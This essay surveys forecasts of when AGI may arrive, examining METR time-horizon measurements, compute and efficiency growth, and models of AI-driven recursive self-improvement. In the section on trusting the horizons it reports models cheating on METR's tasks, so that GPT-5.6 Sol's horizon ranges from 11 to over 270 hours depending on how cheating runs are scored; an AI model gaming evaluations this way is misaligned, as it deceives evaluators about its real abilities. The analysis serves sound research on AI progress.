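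The AI Futures Project is among the groups that expect AGI soonest. Its members wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI passes human ability in 2027. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but its members' median dates were later. Critics often treat the title as a prediction nonetheless. In November 2026 the group brought its forecasts forward by five months, according to The Business Times. It now sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The same month, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might come in 2027.

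The scenario's forecasts have held up fairly well so far. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion, but the company's valuation was below forecast. Progress in the length of coding tasks that models can reliably complete was between 0.66 and 1.04 times as fast as predicted. The range is wide because the group's first published graph contained an error. Todd estimates that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

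Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, debated Ege Erdil in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both estimated the probability of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. They had the same event in mind, so this is a real disagreement about progress. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he agrees with Kokotajlo that a 20% chance already calls for serious planning.

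| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
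| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Marcus | AGI as Hassabis defined it in January 2026 | Not this decade |

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, says he shares the definition Hassabis gave in Davos, so his disagreement with the October forecast is largely about progress. He expects no AGI this decade, because current systems invent facts and fall far short of the most creative people.

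Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put human-level AI about a decade away, which in January was still within Hassabis's range. His deeper disagreement is with Brockman over method. LeCun does not believe that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, while Brockman is certain that they will. LeCun has a commercial interest too, because he founded a company to develop an alternative to language models.

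Legg and Hassabis may now disagree about progress too. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so his even chance of minimal AGI by 2028 suggests full AGI in the early 2030s. Hassabis, whose definition is close to Legg's full AGI, now expects it by late 2029. Unless Legg now expects a shorter gap, their different definitions no longer explain their different dates.

### Where sceptical forecasts were overtaken

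Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The survey gave the Millennium Prize Problems as an example, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the solution, and doing so could take years.

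*AI #196*, an edition of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, reports that in November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another problem on the list. The proof exists in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. If either result stands, the median researcher's forecast was off by 28 years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and Marcus had called the idea "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

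Forecasts of test scores and revenue have also been too low. In 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. The panel behind the institute's late median for AGI has therefore recently underestimated progress on questions that have since been resolved.

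Past underestimates don't justify subtracting a fixed number of years from every cautious forecast, because some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though respondents underestimated the result of a cybersecurity test by 20 points. About six years before ChatGPT came out, 352 AI scientists answered another survey. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events and judged them "just right" overall. AGI forecasts also depend on abilities that tests measure badly, and a panel that underestimated progress in mathematics might not underestimate progress in those abilities.

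Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds none. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, slightly below the actual figure of 5.7%.

Todd attributes his errors mainly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress has since kept to the new trend.

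## The argument from measured trends

Many forecasters who expect AGI within a few years argue from trends in computing power and test results. Their argument has four premises:

1. Computing power for AI keeps growing fast, and developers keep getting more out of it.
2. Measured ability rises steadily as computing power and efficiency grow.
3. These trends will hold for a few more years.
4. The systems at the end of those years will be AGI.

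AI that helps with AI research could speed up the trends, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The evidence for past growth in computing power is strong, but the evidence that the trends lead to AGI is much weaker.

### Computing power and efficiency

Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors. For six decades, better manufacturing has increased the computing power that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Developers have also cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together these give:

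1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. Three more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 1,000.

The efficiency factor is the hardest to estimate. Researchers pick an old result, such as the score that an image-recognition program called AlexNet achieved in 2012, and work out how much less computation now produces it. Estimates for modern models go as high as 6 times a year. The difference between 3 and 6 times a year compounds to a factor of eight over three years. The method also doesn't measure how fast new results become possible, because it only tracks the computation needed to match old ones.

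Cheaper computation matters even if AI never gets better. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and efficiency gains alone cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But they warn that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power, which would offset some of the saving.

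They do not claim to know whether each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed amount to a model's ability or multiplies that ability. To find out, researchers need a scale for comparing models made years apart.

### Ability measured in human hours

The best-known scale comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

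METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, mostly with several years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as:

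P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of about that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

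| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
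| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026) and predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 274-fold in three years, which is a little over eight doublings, or one about every four and a half months.

METR's fitted doubling time depends on the starting year. It is 196 days (about six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven) for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

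### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

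*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem with the growth rate. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length again. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, so the 89-day doubling time may partly reflect how unevenly difficulty rises with task length.

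The estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left that could show the limit of its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration that winter might have been a statistical artefact. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

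Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

AI companies also train their models on work like METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, written when METR's task set was smaller, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI has said it targets in training. Solving one or two more tasks would noticeably raise a model's horizon. The companies have commercial reasons to improve their models at such work, so the gains are real but may not carry over to other work.

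In new results METR published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe model capabilities relevant to AI R&D as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

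### The Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if no single benchmark suits both. In Epoch's tables, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

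Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra would be 3.4 doublings in 13 months, or one about every four months. This agrees well with METR's recent trend, but the evidence is only partly independent because the rule comes from models that METR had tested and both measures rely on tasks that are easy to score.

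Whether the index has sped up depends on which models one includes. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on public models alone, there is a case that the pace has not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. METR, which also had access to Anthropic's unreleased models, found that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so one cannot predict ability from computing power alone.

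### Tidy tests and untidy work

Naam has the strongest evidence against reading these horizons literally. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published success rates for tasks of different lengths that their own staff had given to AI. The AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that were about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from the Epoch index were roughly six to nine hours, which is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

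Some of this gap was predictable. METR's testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee. Someone who knows it may finish up to ten times faster, so work that takes the testers an hour might take that person as little as six minutes. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since a computer can score the answers, nobody else is involved, and mistakes seldom do much harm. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of such differences and argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers.

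Witkin's conclusion is too strong. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differed widely. If horizons on real work were shorter than those on the tests by a constant factor, they would still reach the same length, only later. A 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

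But Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than it would have on METR's trend. A few months of data from one company are not conclusive, and researchers may give the models harder work as they come to trust them, which would hold down the success rate. But if the slower growth continues, the tests will become a steadily worse guide to what AI can do at work.

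### From 16 hours to a working year

Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026, reaching a longer task takes log₂(target ÷ 16) doublings, with the target in hours. A month of full-time work (about 167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, and a year (about 2,000 hours) takes 7.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon of a work-month | 50% horizon of a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
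| Four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| Seven months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one month in about 14 months and one year in about 28. If it doubles every seven months, it would take about 24 and 49 months. Company leaders' dates of 2027 to 2029 are therefore close to those projected from the recent trend, if a horizon of a month or a year amounts to AGI.

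The calculation starts from 16 hours, which METR gave as a minimum. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date moves one doubling time earlier. The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time and requires success on only half of the tasks. At 80% success, the horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours on the chart Naam reproduces. That is two doublings shorter, so each date would come eight months later in the four-month row and 14 months later in the seven-month row.

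Extrapolating from real work delays the dates much further. Going from OpenAI's 16 minutes in October 2026 to a work-month at 80% success takes 9.3 doublings. That would happen in November 2029 at four months per doubling, or in March 2032 at seven. OpenAI's recent growth was slower than METR's trend.

The only rough check on the table's projections so far is an estimate by Todd, reported by Naam, that the best available models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, it fits the seven-month row better than the four-month row, since they give 35 and 64 hours respectively for November 2026. However, Todd derived the estimate from a different index, Anthropic's, so it is not a new measurement.

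### Money, chips and power

METR finds that an exponential curve fits its data much better than a straight line, and it sees no sign of a slowdown. This doesn't rule out a ceiling, because growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first. METR notes that small differences in the early data imply very different ceilings.

Growth in investment will probably slow first. A company that spends $100 billion on hardware this year and multiplies that by 2.5 each year will spend nearly $1.6 trillion three years from now. Few companies could pay for that without enormous new revenue from AI. If investment stopped growing while hardware and efficiency improved as before, effective compute would grow 4.5 times a year (1.5 × 3) instead of about 11. If each doubling of the horizon takes the same multiple of effective compute, the four-month doubling time would lengthen to about six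 and a half months, and the seven-month one to more than eleven.

More spending also cannot immediately increase the supply of chips and electricity, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Even if chips get 1.5 times as much computation from each unit of electricity every year, 2.5-fold annual growth in investment would still require about 2.5 times as much power each year. After three years, a one-gigawatt site, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, would need a successor drawing nearly 16 gigawatts. Genewein and colleagues think present investment in energy and data centres makes growth until the end of the decade credible, but they consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its limits by then.

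Training methods may be another reason to expect slower growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It links the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing budgets while it was a small share of them, but they can't once it is a large share. The essay's median estimate is still about three years to AGI, so a slower trend does not by itself make AGI distant.

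METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR said that its understanding of such obstacles had changed several times during the study, and that it was not confident in the conclusion.

### Abilities the trend may not reach

Even if the horizon reaches a year, the result might not be AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's first study provided little information about AGI, beyond evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could finish a year-long software project and still fail at an afternoon's work in another field.

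According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis said in an April interview that the abilities current systems lack include memory, consistency and learning after training ends. Models can lose track of information over long tasks.

Long tasks test some of these abilities. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. In a task that counts as long, such as repairing a complex system, each step depends on what the worker learned from the last. A model is unlikely to finish a year of such work without a good memory and some way to learn as it goes, even if that only means keeping notes. So if the horizon reaches a year, part of Hassabis's list will probably no longer apply, but the horizon may stop growing well before then if developers cannot supply those abilities.

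Consistency is different, because a model fails about half of the tasks at its 50% horizon. If Mythos Preview's horizons are 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%, β in METR's curve is 1, and the curve gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. This is only an extrapolation, since METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. It still shows how much less a model can do when an employer can tolerate only one failure in a hundred.

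OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is an example of uneven ability. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants.

Judgement may be the largest gap. In METR's November tests, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

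*Что будет после AGI*, a Russian-language summary of an essay by Genewein, reports that researchers disagree about whether larger versions of today's systems can overcome such limits, including the lack of continual learning, or new designs are needed. If new designs are needed, the doubling times can't be used to predict when they will arrive. Hassabis has nevertheless moved his forecast for AGI to an earlier date, partly because of progress in AI agents.

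## The argument from AI that does AI research

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Many of the forecasts that predict the earliest arrival of AGI rely on some version of this argument, because self-improvement would let progress outpace the growth of spending on chips.

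The loop has three steps. A laboratory uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest better training methods. It uses the results to build a successor that is more capable, or that does the same work with less computing power. The laboratory then uses the successor for the next round of research, where the new model can take on tasks the old one failed at, or do more work on the same chips.

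People use "recursive self-improvement" for very different degrees of automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes cases where people still do almost all the work. Recursive self-improvement is already happening by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's, so a claim that it has begun may mean very little. It matters more whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep speeding itself up.

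### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress gets faster even when nobody adds researchers or chips. They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers find ways to reach a given level of ability with less training computation. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700 since then. In simplified notation, their condition is:

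s + r × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%:

- s is the rise in the yearly gain in efficiency when efficiency itself is 1% higher, with the same researchers and the same AI helping them.
- r is the rise in that yearly gain when the AI is 1% more capable.
- c is the rise in the AI's capability when efficiency is 1% higher.

The threshold is 1 because growth is proportional. A laboratory that has doubled its efficiency must double its yearly gain to keep growing at the same percentage rate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, s has been well below 1, which means ideas get harder to find and steady progress takes more and more researchers. AI adds the second term, r × c.

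Suppose that s is 0.5 and that a laboratory's first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With the same staff and the same AI, its gain over the next 12 months would be 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as large, but efficiency doubles again only if the gain is twice as large. The laboratory has to make up the remaining factor of 1.41 with better AI.

| | r × c = 0.7 | r × c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in difficulty | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
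| Research gain from better AI | 1.62 times | 1.23 times |
| s + r × c | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling takes | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling takes | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Fourth doubling takes | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |

In the left-hand column, the gains exceed the rise in difficulty, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. In the right-hand column, the gains are smaller than the rise in difficulty, so progress slows even though AI is still helping. Good's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from full automation alone, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could rise faster than the machines improve. Even then, progress can be rapid, because real laboratories also keep adding staff and chips.

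Taken literally, the left-hand column would fit infinitely many doublings into less than eight years (12 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 93 months). Ord shows why nobody should expect this. The curve can only become vertical if the time each round of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, rapidly approaches zero, and training and testing a model always takes some minimum time. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so a round may already be as short as a month or two. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential for ever without becoming infinite at any date.

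### How strong the loop is now

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three terms that must exceed 1. One is the return to research, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1. Another is the response of capability to efficiency. On the Epoch index they put this at about 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The remaining term, x, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index:

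1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Dividing ln 4 by the 16-point gain gives about 0.09. With this estimate, the product is about 0.6. The equivalent figure in the table, r × c ÷ (1 − s), is also 0.6 for the failing example and 1.4 for the successful one.

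The average is probably below even 9%, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and because labour is only part of what research requires. But the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. In METR's polls and interviews for a November report, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By the same arithmetic, that doubling would exceed the threshold if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart. Such answers are weak evidence, however. In May, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to judge their own gains, and criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

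### More automation without more workers

AI can improve by learning to do more kinds of research task, or by using less computing power for the tasks it can already do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls these capability and efficiency, and finds that a self-sustaining loop needs both.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of 1,000 more. Its AI can handle 60% of research tasks. A new version can handle 95% but needs just as much computation for each piece of work. The laboratory can now assign its AI workers to more kinds of task, but it still has only 1,000 of them, so its total research effort is still that of 2,000 workers. If the next version halves the computation, the same chips do the work of 2,000 people and the total can rise to 3,000. Efficiency gains thus enlarge the automated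 workforce as population growth enlarges a human one. They cannot sustain the loop alone either, because the tasks that only people can do would eventually limit progress.

This result depends on an unusual definition of capability. If a model writes better code for the same computing cost, or AI becomes better than the best researchers at choosing research directions, Tadepalli counts that as efficiency rather than capability. So he has not shown that smarter models wouldn't speed up research.

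His two conditions are that the efficiency return and the capability return each exceed 1. He gets an efficiency return of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year in logarithms) by that of research staff (0.86). He derives a capability return of 3.45 from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That assumption is probably too generous, because a model that can work for a week may still be bad at choosing which question to study, a task that may take a good researcher an afternoon.

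Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this figure as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws, and existing estimates of it also vary the most, by a factor of ten.

Tadepalli's near-even result is compatible with the finding that the loop is currently too weak, because the loop could still close later. Both papers put the return to research close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues then reduce it to reflect how much AI contributes today, while Tadepalli works out what happens as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero.

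### Judgement, experiments and data

Cunningham and colleagues cite studies with mixed results on how well AI does research. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research rate highly against human ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined a small sample of four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing what to pursue and in carrying out the work.

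Anthropic has more encouraging evidence on smaller decisions. It compared Claude models' choices about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. Claude's judgement is evidently improving, but it is easier to recognise a good next step than a good research programme.

Experiments may be a harder limit. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A laboratory with a million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on the same chips, and would also need chips to run the researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The one attempt to measure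 how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments was inconclusive. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so 49% would be too high if they turn out to be essential.

Researchers also disagree about how much data limits progress. Some attribute most progress in algorithms to better training data, which can be slow to collect. Others find that new methods mainly let models learn more from the data they have. AI could also help build the practice tasks that reinforcement learning needs, which would ease this limit.

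The loop might also accelerate for a while and then stall. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI eliminates almost all the computation in one of them, the total only halves. Further progress then depends on the other process. Similarly, code that uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps most where a computer can easily check the result.

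METR's finding that Anthropic faced no major obstacle in the coming year is hard to check. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so outsiders cannot tell how METR ruled out a shortage of chips for experiments.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. For its R&D Automation Index, it divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had taken over each one. The share of the work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic has not published the tasks or their individual scores. It also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

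The later evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, puts the speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores at 1.9, close to a doubling. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team reached this figure after spending 11 weeks on internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

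Anthropic was allowed to redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points to these redactions and to the share sale that Anthropic was preparing at the time. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to take the 80% judgement on trust.

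In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote the definition and made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that month that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, making Astra its first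 publicly released model with that rating (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the methods, Wen (2026) concludes that published studies do not yet establish self-improvement that reliably accelerates. Wen does find systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones.

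### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be close to zero if that work never delayed the next model. For example, people who no longer have to write code may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Measures of activity can rise much faster than progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and some staff felt 12 times as productive, while benchmark scores rose about twice as fast. People also do more work when each task takes less effort. A team that can run 50 analyses with the effort one used to take will run many that it would rightly have skipped before.

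The index can also understate how much AI speeds up research. METR found that much of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant on work that Claude doesn't lead. This may explain how a 1.9-fold speed-up is possible when the tasks Claude leads could account for at most a 1.35-fold one.

Even a real gain in productivity may speed up progress only temporarily. If AI doubled research effort once and then stopped improving as a researcher, progress would speed up at first, then slow as ideas got harder to find, back towards the rate set by the growth of staff and chips. A lasting acceleration requires AI's contribution to keep growing.

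### What the loop does to the dates

If METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year in July 2028. If each doubling from December 2026 instead took 13% less time than the one before, as in the successful example above, the date would move only to early 2028. If the pace doubled at once and stayed there, it would move to September 2027. Both of these earlier dates assume that horizons improve in step with efficiency. A loop that barely sustains itself would therefore bring the date forward by only a few months, and the more dramatic forecasts need a loop well above the threshold for sustaining itself. The trend already includes some of the acceleration at Anthropic, so adding all of it would count that part twice.

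Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Forecasters in an August 2025 METR study were more doubtful. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The recent acceleration surprised METR's own team, which is a reason to raise those two estimates somewhat.

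A closed loop might still not lead straight to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow abilities that improve algorithms are more likely to accelerate first than the broad abilities that other work requires. AI could then improve quickly at coding and mathematics while remaining poor at judgement and at learning on the job. But an AI that was very good at this narrow research might discover how to make models learn from a few examples, and the gains would then spread quickly.

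If AI research done by AI never becomes self-sustaining, the intelligence explosion that Kokotajlo considers more likely than not before 2029 will not happen. Legg's forecast of an even chance of minimal AGI by 2028 could still hold, because the trend in time horizons may continue anyway. If AI's help with research stopped growing and time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach a working year in April 2030, a few months after the end of Hassabis's range.

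## Why AGI could transform growth quickly

It takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker, but a factory can make a chip in a few months. If AGI can do any job and runs on chips, an economy can add workers as fast as it can build the hardware. Standard economic models then give growth rates far above anything on record, so some economists cannot see how AGI could arrive without a large economic shock.

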